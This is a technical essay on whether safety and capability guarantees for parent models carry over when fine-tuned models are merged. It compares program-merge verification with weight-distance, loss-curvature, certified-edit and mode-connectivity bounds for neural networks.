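When two programmers change the same lines, the merge tool reports a textual conflict and a person decides how to resolve it. Task arithmetic and TIES combine all overlapping weight changes by formula, without flagging any for review.

A merge without textual conflicts can still produce a wrong program, a failure called a semantic conflict. Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, describe two programmers who fix the same bug in different places, each by adding 1 to *x*. The merged program adds 2. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, describe a program that tidied up the spaces in a text twice. Two programmers each removed a different one of the two steps, so the merged program never tidies the spaces. Merging two fine-tuned models could fail in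 the same way if each had lost a different one of two redundant safeguards.

In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) measured how often this happens. They repeated the past merges of three open-source projects with usable test suites, built each result and ran the tests.

| Project | Merges without textual conflict | Failed to build | Failed tests | Share that failed |
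|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,135 | 2 | 53 | 4.8% |
| Perl5 | 171 | 7 | 51 | 33.9% |
| Voldemort | 122 | 15 | 5 | 16.4% |
| Total | 1,428 | 24 | 109 | 9.3% |

About one clean merge in eleven (9.3%) failed to build or failed its tests, with large differences between projects. The paper states in one place that 33% of 399 clean merges failed, but by its own counts 399 is the number of conflicts of all kinds, and build and test failures make up a third of those. The 9.3% rate may overstate the harm done by merging, because some of the failures may already have been present in one of the variants. It also leaves out any problems that the existing tests could not detect.

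Existing tests are poorly suited to checking merged code. *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that each programmer writes tests without knowing about the other's changes, so the tests may never follow a path through the program that includes both. Component audits of a medical model and a coding model have the same gap if no prompt draws on both kinds of training.

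Generating new tests after a merge catches only a minority of conflicts. Ji and colleagues' tool found 45 of 389 known conflicts in three-way merges, or 12%. Da Silva and colleagues' tool runs its generated tests on the base, both variants and the merged program, and looks, for example, for tests that fail only on the merged program. It found 9 of 28 conflicts and raised few false alarms. A warning from such a tool deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a merge is sound.

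### A theorem about merged programs

Horwitz, Prins and Reps (1989), in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, wanted a guarantee about the merged program's behaviour. They assumed that every change in behaviour from the base is intentional, so the merged program has to preserve it. Write *x* with a subscript for the final value of a variable *x* in each version, when all versions start from the same state. The merged program must satisfy

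$$\begin{aligned} x_A \ne x_O &\;\Rightarrow\; x_M = x_A \\ x_B \ne x_O &\;\Rightarrow\; x_M = x_B \\ x_A = x_B = x_O &\;\Rightarrow\; x_M = x_O \end{aligned}$$

If O, A and B all give different values, no merged program can meet these conditions, and the variants interfere. (This "interference" between edits is a separate idea from the noninterference of secret inputs.)

No algorithm can decide in general whether an edit changes a program's behaviour, so Horwitz and colleagues use a cautious approximation called slicing, which collects all the statements that could influence a given variable. If an edit affects any statement in the slice, the algorithm treats the variable as possibly changed. It then either reports possible interference or builds a merged program. Their Integration Theorem guarantees that a program built this way satisfies all three conditions, for every starting state on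 which O, A and B finish running. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, by Yang, Horwitz and Reps, calls the original algorithm too conservative because it does not recognise edits that change a program's text but preserve its meaning. The original algorithm also handles only a small language of assignments, conditions and loops.

Within that language, a bound proved for both variants transfers fully to the merged program, because under the three conditions *x* in the merged program always equals *x* in A or *x* in B. If an auditor has proved that *x* never exceeds 1 in either variant, then it never exceeds 1 in the merged program, and the auditor doesn't have to run the merged program to know this.

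The argument covers one variable at a time. Let *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 represent the two capabilities in Spera's counterexample, which are harmless alone but unsafe together. The base program has neither, A sets *x* to 1, and B sets *y* to 1. The edits do not interfere, and the merged program preserves both. Even a provably faithful merge can break a safety rule that forbids a combination of capabilities.

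### Verifying the merge itself

SafeMerge, Sousa and colleagues' tool, checks the same three conditions on the outputs of real Java methods. Unlike the 1989 algorithm, it takes a finished merge as input and tries to prove it correct without running it. It first aligns O, A, B and M and extracts the code they share, leaving a hole wherever they differ. It then represents each version as the shared program plus a short list of edits that fill the holes. SafeMerge analyses the edits in detail across all four versions together. For shared code, it records only which variables depend on which others, and treats the computation as an unknown function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

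In one example from the RxJava library, A moves the statement that sets a clock, and B adds a check that skips cancelled actions. SafeMerge proves that the clock in M always matches the clock in A, and that the results of the actions in M match those in B.

Sousa and colleagues tried SafeMerge on 52 merges from nine Java projects, in which both sides had edited the same method. It verified 39 and gave warnings on 13. The researchers confirmed 11 of the warnings by hand as violations of the three conditions, though a developer may have intended some of them. An ordinary text-merging tool reported no conflict in 38 of the 52 cases, including three of the confirmed violations. The average check took half a second. SafeMerge can work this fast because it leaves shared code abstract. On a program of 800 lines with 32 edits, it needed about ten seconds, while a version that analysed all the code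 of all four programs together ran out of time.

Ji and colleagues found a gap in the published verification algorithm. It accepts a merge if the first two conditions hold *or* all four versions agree. When O, A and B agree, the first two conditions hold automatically, so the algorithm accepts the merge whatever M does. In their example, a method takes a flag and returns *x*. One programmer adds a line that switches the flag off, and the other adds a line that increases *x* by 1 if the flag is off. If the flag starts on, the base and both variants return *x*, but the merged method returns *x* + 1. Similarly, in the network *v*·*w*·*x* with both weights at 0, changing either weight alone has no effect, but changing both can change the output.

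Requiring all three conditions excludes conflicts that appear only when both edits are present, but the 39 verified merges passed only the weaker check, which cannot exclude them. SafeMerge also assumes that code in other classes has not changed, and it does not cover concurrency or exceptions.

### What merged weights lack

The simplest reason these proofs are possible for programs is that the parts survive being combined. Khouass, Attiogbé and Messabihi (2021), in *Modeling and Analysis of the Landing Gear System with the Generalized Contracts*, use "composability" for the property that components keep their structure inside the larger system, and "compositionality" for inferring the system's properties from those of its components. Assume-guarantee rules require composability, since M₁ can keep its guarantee only if M₁ is still there. When a developer averages two models, neither parent's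 weights remain. Stacked adapters do keep their own matrices, so a contract for an adapter would at least refer to something present in the final model.

Programs also have named interfaces, which limit how far an edit can reach. Slicing is useful because most statements in a program do not affect a given variable. In a neural network, nearly every weight can influence every output, so a slice would contain almost the whole model, and Horwitz and colleagues' algorithm would report possible interference for practically every merge. For adapters, developers could create interfaces between layers, as in the example of *v* and *w*. Each adapter's contract would assume a range for incoming signals and guarantee a range for outgoing signals. Someone would still have to connect those ranges to a property that matters, such as refusing harmful requests.

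Separate state is harder to achieve. Brackin and colleagues' version of restrictiveness for systems that share variables distinguishes the variables that outsiders can change from those that only the system itself can change. Avionics engineers enforce such a separation with partitions between programs on the same computer. In a weight merge, every parent can change every parameter. Restricting each adapter to different layers would separate the weights, but signals would still pass through every layer. A service that routes each request to one parent preserves the separation completely, but it must store both models instead of one merged model.

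A specification for each change would be the easiest to provide, but programmers rarely write one. Horwitz and colleagues considered merging by specification and set the idea aside partly for that reason. Da Silva and colleagues use generated tests as a partial substitute. A model developer could publish prompts whose answers the fine-tuning is meant to change and prompts whose answers it should not change.

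For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the three conditions define what a merge should do on every prompt, since O, A and B cannot all give different answers. If the base model and the coding model comply with a harmful request and a safety-tuned model refuses, the merged model should refuse. If all three refuse, it should also refuse. This last condition failed when two updates each reduced a refusal margin by 0.6. The conditions are much too strict for exact output probabilities. Ji and colleagues describe a program that computes income as salary, to which one programmer adds stock earnings and another adds rent. The sensible merge adds both, but it violates the conditions because the original and the two edited versions all give different totals. Task arithmetic is designed to add changes together in this way.

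SafeMerge's main shortcut is of little help in proving that a merged model meets its specification. The shortcut relies on shared code giving equal outputs for equal inputs. In a network with two adapters, an unedited layer after the first adapter receives slightly different inputs than it did in the base model, so the shortcut provides no information about its output. Full fine-tuning leaves hardly any shared code. A verifier for merged models would instead need to rely on a limit on how much the output can change when the weights or the incoming signals change by a small amount.

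## Guarantees from the distance between weights

Anyone with the files of a parent model and a merged model can measure the distance between their weights without running either model. If a small weight distance guaranteed a small difference in behaviour, the parent's audit would carry over to the merged model with a known loss of precision. The argument has two steps, one from weights to outputs and one from outputs to the failure rate the auditor measured. Both steps have proofs, but for a language model the resulting bounds are too weak to use. Better results exist for narrower claims about average loss, edits to a network's last layer, and networks with a few thousand neurons.

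### From weights to outputs

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Take a network of *L* layers, each a matrix of norm at most *s* followed by ReLUs, and suppose that a merge changes each matrix by another matrix of norm at most *d*. Write *e*ᵢ for the distance between the two networks' signals after layer *i*. It has two sources. The changed layer stretches whatever difference it receives, and the change itself acts on the original signal:

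$$e_i \le (s+d)\,e_{i-1} + d\,s^{\,i-1}\,\|x\|$$

ReLUs never enlarge a difference, so they add nothing. Starting from *e*₀ = 0 and applying the inequality *L* times gives

$$\|f_{\text{merged}}(x) - f_{\text{parent}}(x)\| \le \big((s+d)^L - s^L\big)\,\|x\|$$

In the network *v*·*w*·*x*, both weights started at 0.1 and each rose by 0.9. The formula gives 1² − 0.1² = 0.99, which equals the change from 0.01 to 1.00 that separate audits failed to predict. Cross terms cannot push the change past this bound, because the bound already includes every cross term at its worst-case value.

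That caution can make the bound very loose in deep networks. If each of 32 layers changes by 0.1%, the output moves by at most about 0.03 times the length of the input when *s* = 1. When *s* = 1.5, the limit rises to about 14,000 times the length of the input, because 1.5³² is about 431,000.

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) proves a bound of this kind that holds if no layer changes by more than 1/*L* of its norm. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) criticises the way researchers use this bound for leaving little room to exploit structure in the weights. Growth with depth appears in experiments as well as in cautious proofs. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) reports that loss and gradients changed almost exponentially in deep test networks,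 so it measures the distance between two networks by multiplying the relative changes of their layers.

Language models also contain attention, which needs its own bounds. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, treats a transformer as a chain of blocks and replaces each block with an approximate copy. If the copy of block *i* is off by at most εᵢ, and block *j* stretches differences by a factor of at most *L*ⱼ, the final error is at most

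$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j$$

Andric proved this theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. It also applies to a merge if the merged model's blocks are treated as approximate copies of the parent's. The difficulty is the size of the stretching factors. For TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights in 22 blocks, Andric's upper bounds on these factors ranged from 160,000 to 600,000 for five of the blocks.

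These figures are far from ordinary behaviour, as one of Andric's edits shows. Shrinking part of block 15 to a third of its strength changed the signal there by up to 4.26 and the final signal by up to 42.23, so the later blocks amplified the change about tenfold. With a factor of 160,000 for each of the six later blocks, the theorem allows an amplification of about 10³¹. Even those factors rest partly on bounds that hold only for signals within a distance of 1, and this edit moved the signal by more than 4. The tenfold figure comes from a small set of prompts and does not guarantee the same for others. After the edit, the model also refused three of twelve harmful requests, up from none, so changing one part of one block was enough to affect refusal.

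Developers could train models to have smaller factors, but so far this has made the models much less accurate. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a model with 145 million weights whose output provably changes by less than ten times any change in its input. It predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

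### From outputs to failure rates

Suppose that someone did prove that two language models have similar outputs. The auditor still needs a statement about the probability of a harmful response. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. Harmful responses are one such set, so the merged model's failure rate exceeds the parent's by at most this distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance through the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are:

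$$|p_{\text{merged}} - p_{\text{parent}}| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. At 0.001 nats (natural-log units) per token, a 500-token response has a divergence of 0.5 nats, and the inequality allows the failure rate to change by up to 50 percentage points. If a parent fails on 0.1% of requests, the merged model could fail on about half of all requests.

The two steps can be joined into one formula. If no logit moves by more than η, the divergence per token is at most η²/2, so over *T* tokens

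$$|p_{\text{merged}} - p_{\text{parent}}| \le \tfrac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{T}$$

In the favourable case above, with *s* = 1, inputs of length 1 and a change of 0.1% per layer, η is about 0.03. The failure rate over 500 tokens could still change by 0.36. Limiting the change in failure rate to 0.001 would require that no logit move by more than 0.00009.

Pinsker's inequality is especially loose for rare failures. Comparing the two failure probabilities directly gives a tighter bound, under which a failure rate of 0.1% cannot double unless the total divergence is at least 0.0003 nats. Pinsker's inequality rules out a doubling only below 0.000002 nats. But at the 0.5 nats of the example, even the tighter bound allows the failure rate to reach about 40%. An auditor could instead measure the actual divergence, which is usually far below the worst case, but this requires running the merged model on prompts,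 and the auditor might as well score its answers then.

### Measuring distance by its effect on loss

Norm bounds give the same guarantee for all weight changes of equal size, but in practice a model's loss rises steeply in a few directions of weight space and hardly at all in most others. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) uses curvature to bound the effect of a merge on each parent's average loss on its own task.

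Moayedikia calls a set of task vectors ε-composable at given merge weights if the merged model's loss on every task *k* is at most ε above that of the parent trained for it:

$$\mathcal L_k(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \le \mathcal L_k(\theta_k) + \varepsilon$$

Because the definition compares the merged model only with its parents, two useless parents can be perfectly composable. The difference between the merged model and parent *k* is

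$$d_k = (\lambda_k - 1)\,\tau_k + \sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j\tau_j$$

With two parents and merge weights of 1, *d*₁ is simply the second parent's task vector. The interference functional weights this difference by the Hessian *H*ₖ of task *k*:

$$\Omega_k = d_k^{\top} H_k\, d_k$$

Expanding the squared distance between the merged model's weights and parent *k*'s weights gives three terms. The first comes from the other parents' task vectors, and the second from shrinking parent *k*'s own task vector when its merge weight is below 1. The third depends on how the other parents' task vectors align with parent *k*'s. When developers average two models, this third term increases the distance if the task vectors point in opposing directions and reduces it if they point in similar directions.

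Moayedikia's main bound is

$$\mathcal L_k(\theta_{\text{merged}}) - \mathcal L_k(\theta_k) \le \tfrac12\Omega_k + \epsilon_g\|d_k\| + \tfrac{\rho}{6}\|d_k\|^3$$

The first term is the damage predicted from the curvature at the parent. The second accounts for training that stopped before the loss reached its minimum, with ε_g bounding the remaining slope. The third accounts for changes in curvature between the parent and the merged model, at a rate of at most ρ. The slope term can dominate for very small moves, and the cubic term dominates for large ones.

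A two-dimensional example shows why curvature matters. Suppose the first parent's loss has curvature 1 along one axis and 100 along the other, and its task vector lies along the first axis. The second parent's task vector has length 0.1, and both merge weights are 1. If the second task vector lies along the first axis, the excess loss is ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005. If it lies along the second axis, the excess loss is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The weight distance is the same in both cases, but the excess loss differs by a factor of 100. The task vectors are at right angles in the worse case, although researchers often take right angles as a sign that a merge will go well.

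Both figures are exact because the example's loss is quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere. For quadratic losses, the excess loss equals ½Ωₖ, so the parents are ε-composable if and only if no Ωₖ exceeds 2ε. A failed check therefore means that the merge does more damage than ε. For other losses, a failed check does not prove this, because the higher-order terms may cancel the damage.

A developer can use the bound to screen a merge before performing it. The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute in full, but common training algorithms keep a running average of the squared gradient for each weight, which roughly indicates curvature. The screen computes each *d*ₖ, weights it by these averages, adds allowances for the other terms, and compares the total with ε. This requires no data and no model runs. The estimated interference is a convex function of the merge weights (any local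 minimum is also a global minimum), so a simple search can find the merge weights that minimise it.

### Training for unknown partners

The screen requires every parent's weights. Moayedikia also proposes a way to limit interference before the partners are known. Each developer adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to μ/2 times the squared distance from the base model. The squared distance is weighted by *S*₀, an estimate of the base model's curvature, and all developers use the same μ and *S*₀.

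Training starts at the base model, where the penalty is zero. If the total objective ends no higher than it began, the penalty cannot exceed Δ, the amount by which the task's own loss fell. This limits the weighted squared length of the task vector to 2Δ/μ. If, in addition, no task's curvature ever exceeds *c* times *S*₀, then the interference after merging satisfies

$$\Omega_k \le \frac{2c}{\mu}\Big(|\lambda_k-1|\sqrt{\Delta_k} + \sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j\sqrt{\Delta_j}\Big)^2$$

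Suppose two parents each reduced their loss by 0.5, with *c* = 4 and μ = 100. Then ½Ωₖ is at most 4 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.02, whether the developer adds the full task vectors or averages the models. This bound is close to a certificate for one component that holds for any partner trained under the same rules, like the budget of 0.1 per update in the earlier example of a limited score. The ceiling rises quickly as more parents join, so each parent's budget shrinks. With ten parents and merge weights of 1, the ceiling is 81 × 0.02, or 1.62.

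A more serious problem is that the penalty stops training before the task's own loss reaches its minimum, so the loss still slopes at the parent, and a merge can move the weights in a direction that raises it. Moayedikia bounds this effect too, but the bound has no factor of 1/μ. For the two parents above, it is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which raises the certified damage from 0.02 to 1.02 before the cubic term is added. Fine-tuning reduced each loss by only 0.5, so under this certificate a merge could undo twice the benefit of training.

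### How the loss bounds fared in tests

Moayedikia first tested the main bound on logistic regression, a simple classifier with 15 weights for which every quantity can be computed exactly. The bound held in all 40 cases at every merge strength. With a merge weight of 1, it was typically 1.8 times the true excess loss. The curvature term alone was off by a median of 22% and stayed within 10% only up to about a third of the full merge weight. Moayedikia obtained ρ by measuring how the curvature changed along the line to the merged model, which is hardly practical with billions of weights.

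The ceiling from merge-aware training also held in every logistic-regression run, but it was 17 to 220 times higher than the true interference. With the strongest penalty, the slope effect that the ceiling leaves out was more than 200 times larger than the effect it controls. The penalty improved the merged model's loss by at most 0.5%.

The test on a language model was less encouraging. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT-base, an older model with about 110 million weights, on four language tasks, then merged five pairs of the resulting models by four methods at two merge weights. Repeating everything with three random seeds gave 240 measurements of damage. The table shows the rank correlation of that damage with the interference functional and with plain squared weight distance. A correlation of 1 means the measure ranks the merges exactly in order of damage, and 0 means it gives no information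 about the order. Fisher-weighted averaging sets each merged weight closer to its value in the parent for which that weight seems more important.

| Merges compared | Interference functional | Plain weight distance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Merge weight 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Merge weight 1 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TIES | 0.47 | 0.65 |
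| DARE | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Plain distance did better in every row. Most of the functional's overall correlation came from the difference between the two merge weights, because larger merge weights do more damage and also give larger values of Ωₖ. Moayedikia suggests that the squared gradients may be a poor substitute for the Hessian, but could not separate this explanation from a failure of the quadratic model. The penalties were too weak to shorten the task vectors meaningfully, so the experiment did not test merge-aware training.

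The unknown constants are a bigger obstacle to a certificate than the weak correlations. Computing the bound for a language model requires ρ, δ (the error of the curvature estimate) and, for merge-aware training, the constant *c*. Moayedikia states that δ cannot be observed from training statistics, because computing it requires the true Hessian, and that *c* is uncertain for the same reason. Setting the unknown constants to zero turns the bound into a score for ranking merges, which is not a guarantee.

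Even if every constant were known, the bound would apply only to average loss, which is not a safety property. Suppose harmful requests make up 0.1% of a task's data and a merge raises the loss on each of them by 5 nats. The average loss rises by only 0.005, the same as in the harmless case of the two-direction example, but the probability of the correct refusal falls by a factor of about 150.

An auditor could narrow this gap by applying the bound to a loss that measures safety, such as the negative log probability of refusal, averaged over harmful requests. If the parent's average loss is 0.001 and the bound allows an increase of 0.005, the merged model's average is at most 0.006. Any request that the merged model refuses less than half the time has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so such requests make up at most 0.9% of the total. This would be a safety claim about the merged model,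 but it would still depend on constants that nobody can measure in a large model.

### Certified regions and certified edits

Another approach is to prove in advance that a whole region of weight space is safe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) computes a connected region in which every model provably meets a specification. A developer can then train with any data and any algorithm, as long as the last step moves the result into the region. This guarantee is stronger than a safety basin, which rests on measurements at sampled points. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for reinforcement-learning policies (models that choose actions). Its region is a box that gives each weight an allowed range around its original value, and its guarantee covers a fixed set of states.

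A box that contains both parents also contains their average, but it may not contain the model with both task vectors added in full. The same is true of the shared safe sets of the toy networks. A region that is only connected may not contain the average, because it can curve around the point halfway between the parents.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) certifies sets of edits to much larger models. Quantized models store each weight in a few bits, so each weight can take only a few values. The certificates cover edits to the output head, the last matrix in the model, which turns the final signal into one score per token. For each text in a declared set, the method finds the margin between the top-scoring token and each rival. It then adds up the most that all the permitted edits could lower the top token's score and raise the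 rival's. If this total is smaller than the margin for every rival, no combination of these edits can change the prediction.

For example, suppose every weight is 1 or −1 and multiplies a signal no larger than 0.01 in size. Flipping one weight's sign then changes a score by at most 0.02. If the certificate allows up to 20 flips in each token's row, the top token's score can fall by at most 0.4 and a rival's can rise by at most 0.4, so the prediction cannot change wherever the margin exceeds 0.8.

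In GPT-2, Eamaz and Soltanalian certified 50,623 weights whose signs may flip in any combination without changing a prediction on any of 23,735 declared texts. For two larger models they used a statistical bound, which they obtained by checking 8,192 new texts:

| Model | Weights free to change sign | Bound on the probability that any permitted combination changes a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B (7 billion weights) | 27,550 | 0.217% or 0.260% |
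| SmolLM2-1.7B (1.7 billion weights) | 21,874 | 0.121% or 0.292% |

The two figures for each model come from different levels of precision in its cache, which stores intermediate results. The certificate also depends on this precision. In GPT-2, only 77% of the certified signs stayed safe across all five cache settings the researchers tried. A certificate of this kind therefore has to specify how the model will run as well as which weights may change.

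The method works where weight distance fails because it chooses weights individually. A guarantee for all edits within a certain distance fails if one of those edits can change even a single sensitive weight too much. On SmolLM2, with a limit of 1% on changed continuations, the method certified 32,768 weights together. Sets of weights chosen by magnitude did not pass at any size tested.

Two developers who edit only certified weights, and only to permitted values, could combine their edits without a new test. They could also average their edits, because the scores depend linearly on these weights. This only works if the rest of the network stays fixed, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer. Eamaz and Soltanalian state that separate audits of layers are not valid for ordinary dense models, where changes in different layers interact. They prove an exception for models divided into experts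 when a fixed router sends each input to a single expert and the loss depends only on that expert. A router that mixes several experts requires a joint certificate.

The certified edits also leave every covered prediction unchanged. That is useful for compressing a model, but developers fine-tune and merge models to change what they do. An auditor could cover only harmful requests and allow the model's other predictions to change. The certificate would then guarantee that the edited model still refuses any covered request the original model refused.

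### Reusing a proof after the weights change

For small networks, software can prove that a property holds for every input in a set, and researchers have studied how much of a proof still holds after the weights change. Many of these verifiers first compute a rough bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose, they split the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU is on and one where it is off. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when the bound is tight enough at every leaf.

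*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) found that a network and a slightly altered copy often need similar trees. Its tool, IVAN, starts from the original network's tree, removes splits that helped little, and checks the remaining cases on the new weights. In a small example, this cuts the checks from nine to three. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons. Most proofs concerned robustness, meaning small changes to an image cannot change its classification.

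IVAN's speed advantage shrinks as the weights change more. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was still faster than starting over on all five image classifiers. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related shortcut called a template. A template is a set of possible signals at some middle layer and a proof that the rest of the network handles all of them correctly. If a new problem produces only signals within the set, the verifier can stop at that layer. Templates could in principle help verify merges that leave the later layers unchanged, although they were tested on new inputs to the same network.

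The experiments used image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. Templates covered from none to about 99% of the new problems, depending on the network and its training. When templates covered few problems, an earlier method that always used them made verification up to 14% slower. A tool that predicts when templates will help was on average 1.13 times as fast as that method.

These shortcuts save time but still require a check of the altered network. Ugare and colleagues also prove one result that removes the need for a check, for networks that differ only in their last layer. If the original proof leaves a margin *m*, the signals reaching the last layer have length at most *r*, and the property weights the outputs by a vector *C*, then the same verdict holds for every change to that layer of size at most

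$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|C\|\,r}$$

With *m* = 2, *r* = 10 and ‖*C*‖ = 1, the radius is 0.2. If two developers each change the last layer of a verified base network by at most 0.2, the average of their networks is also within the radius, so the proof for the base covers it. If they add both updates in full, each update can be at most 0.1. This kind of merge requires one proof and two distance measurements, and the merged network doesn't need to be tested. Ugare and colleagues left bounds for changes across several layers to future work, but most merges of language models change every layer.

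## Guarantees from the path between models

When a developer averages two models, the merged model lies on the straight line between them in weight space. An auditor could therefore look for a guarantee that covers the whole line, instead of bounding the merged model's distance from one of the original models. In one idealised case, such a guarantee is exact and doesn't require running the merged model.

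### Averages when outputs are linear in the weights

Suppose that for every input *x*, the model's output changes linearly with its weights. Averaging the weights then averages the outputs:

$$f(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2,\,x) = \alpha f(\theta_1,x) + (1-\alpha) f(\theta_2,x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Suppose also that the acceptable outputs for *x* form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable outputs contains only acceptable outputs. The merged model's output lies on the line between its parents' outputs, so it is acceptable if both of theirs are. The argument works for any number of parents. A ceiling on a score defines a convex set, and so does the requirement that one particular refusal token score higher than every other token.

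Failure rates also transfer in this case. The merged model can fail only on inputs where at least one parent fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of the parents' rates. In the opening case, neither parent failed on any audit prompt. If both auditors used the same 3,000 independent prompts, the 0.1% bound also applies to the merged model, with 95% confidence. If they used different prompts, the bound is 0.2%, with 90% confidence.

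Convexity is easy to lose, however. Suppose a model can refuse a request by apologising or by giving a warning, and it responds in whichever way scores highest:

| | Apology | Warning | Compliance | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | refuses |
| Parent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | refuses |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | complies |

Both parents refuse, but their average complies, because the condition "some refusal beats compliance" does not define a convex set. To use the guarantee, an auditor would have to check that both parents refuse in the same way.

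The guarantee also does not cover task arithmetic with merge weights of 1. Adding both task vectors to the base gives θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀, so the merged output is

$$f(\theta_1,x) + f(\theta_2,x) - f(\theta_0,x)$$

When the merge weights add up to more than 1, the base model is subtracted, and the result can fall outside the range of the parents' values. In the earlier example, two parent refusal margins of 0.4 and a base margin of 1 gave 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Merge weights that are not negative and add up to 1 give a weighted average of the parents. If they add up to less than 1, the base model makes up the remainder, so its output has to be acceptable too.

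Adding task vectors can fail even when the parent models are identical, because the sum moves the merged model twice as far from the base as either parent. Averaging identical parents changes nothing. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* tested this doubling on Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, using the task vector from the base to the instruction-tuned ("instruct") version. The score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 77% to 10%.

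Real networks are not linear in their weights, but an auditor can allow for some curvature. Let *t* run from 0 at one parent to 1 at the other, and suppose that the second derivative of a score with respect to *t* never exceeds *K* in absolute value. The score then differs from the straight-line mixture of the parents' scores by at most *K*/8. If both parents score below a limit by at least *K*/8, every weighted average of the two models stays within that limit.

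This allowance is exact for the network *v*·*w*·*x*. One parent had *v* = 0 and *w* = 1, and the other had *v* = 1 and *w* = 0, so both output zero. On the line between them the output is *t*(1 − *t*)*x*. For positive *x*, its second derivative has size 2*x*, so the allowance is *x*/4, which is the output we got by averaging the two parents. For a language model, *K* is as hard to obtain as the curvature constants in Moayedikia's bound.

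### Loss barriers

Linear outputs have a further consequence. The usual training loss is a convex function of the outputs, so the merged model's loss never exceeds the corresponding average of its parents' losses. Researchers look for the same pattern in ordinary networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* defines the barrier at a point on the line as

$$B(\alpha) = \mathcal L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \big[\alpha\,\mathcal L(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L(\theta_2)\big]$$

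The loss barrier is the largest value of *B* along the line. Two models are linearly mode connected if their losses are similar and the barrier is close to zero. (With similar losses, it makes little difference whether one subtracts this weighted average or the plain average of the two losses.)

If the barrier is at most ε, the merged model's loss is at most ε above the weighted average of its parents' losses. But measuring the barrier means running models on the line between the parents, including the merged model. To rely on the parents' results alone, the developer needs a reason to expect a low barrier before anyone runs the merged model.

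When models are linearly connected, the usual reason is shared training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* cites a 2020 result by Frankle and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuned models stay linearly connected to the model they started from. This is an observed pattern, with the exceptions described earlier.

Models trained separately need their internal units aligned first. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this alignment to much larger models than before. They used transformations that change a transformer's weights but not its outputs, such as reordering attention heads or rotating the coordinates that all layers share. They transformed both models, whereas earlier methods transformed one to match the other. At each training step, they picked a random point on the line between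 the two models' weights, measured the loss of the model there, and adjusted the transformations to reduce it.

For two versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, this reduced the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. At the worst point on the line, the typical probability of the correct next token was about four-fifths of the parents' level. For two versions of Pythia-6.9B, the barrier fell to 0.18. For a pair of OLMo-7B models, it fell from 8.10, but only to 1.53, at which the typical probability is about a fifth of the parents' level. Size alone does not explain the difference, and Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training also matter.

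The transformations preserve each parent's outputs, so audits of the parents remain valid after alignment. But Li and Shen found the low barrier by running tens of thousands of interpolated models on text, so it does not follow from audits of the parents.

The barrier also applies only to the text it was measured on, a collection of Wikipedia articles that was also used to learn the transformations. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9% and the merged model 64.4%. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the score fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who looked only at the barrier of 0.23 would not have expected such large losses.

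### Rare failures on a flat path

Even a barrier of exactly zero would not rule out new failures, because the average loss can stay low even if a few answers are ruined. Moayedikia's bound has the same limitation.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (*BUMP*, 2026) counted how many answers change along the path between two image classifiers. They trained 100 networks to sort small pictures into ten classes, aligned them in pairs, and measured accuracy along the line between the two networks in each pair. Accuracy rose a short way in from each end, then fell towards the middle. In their widest main setting, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network improved accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not improve it.

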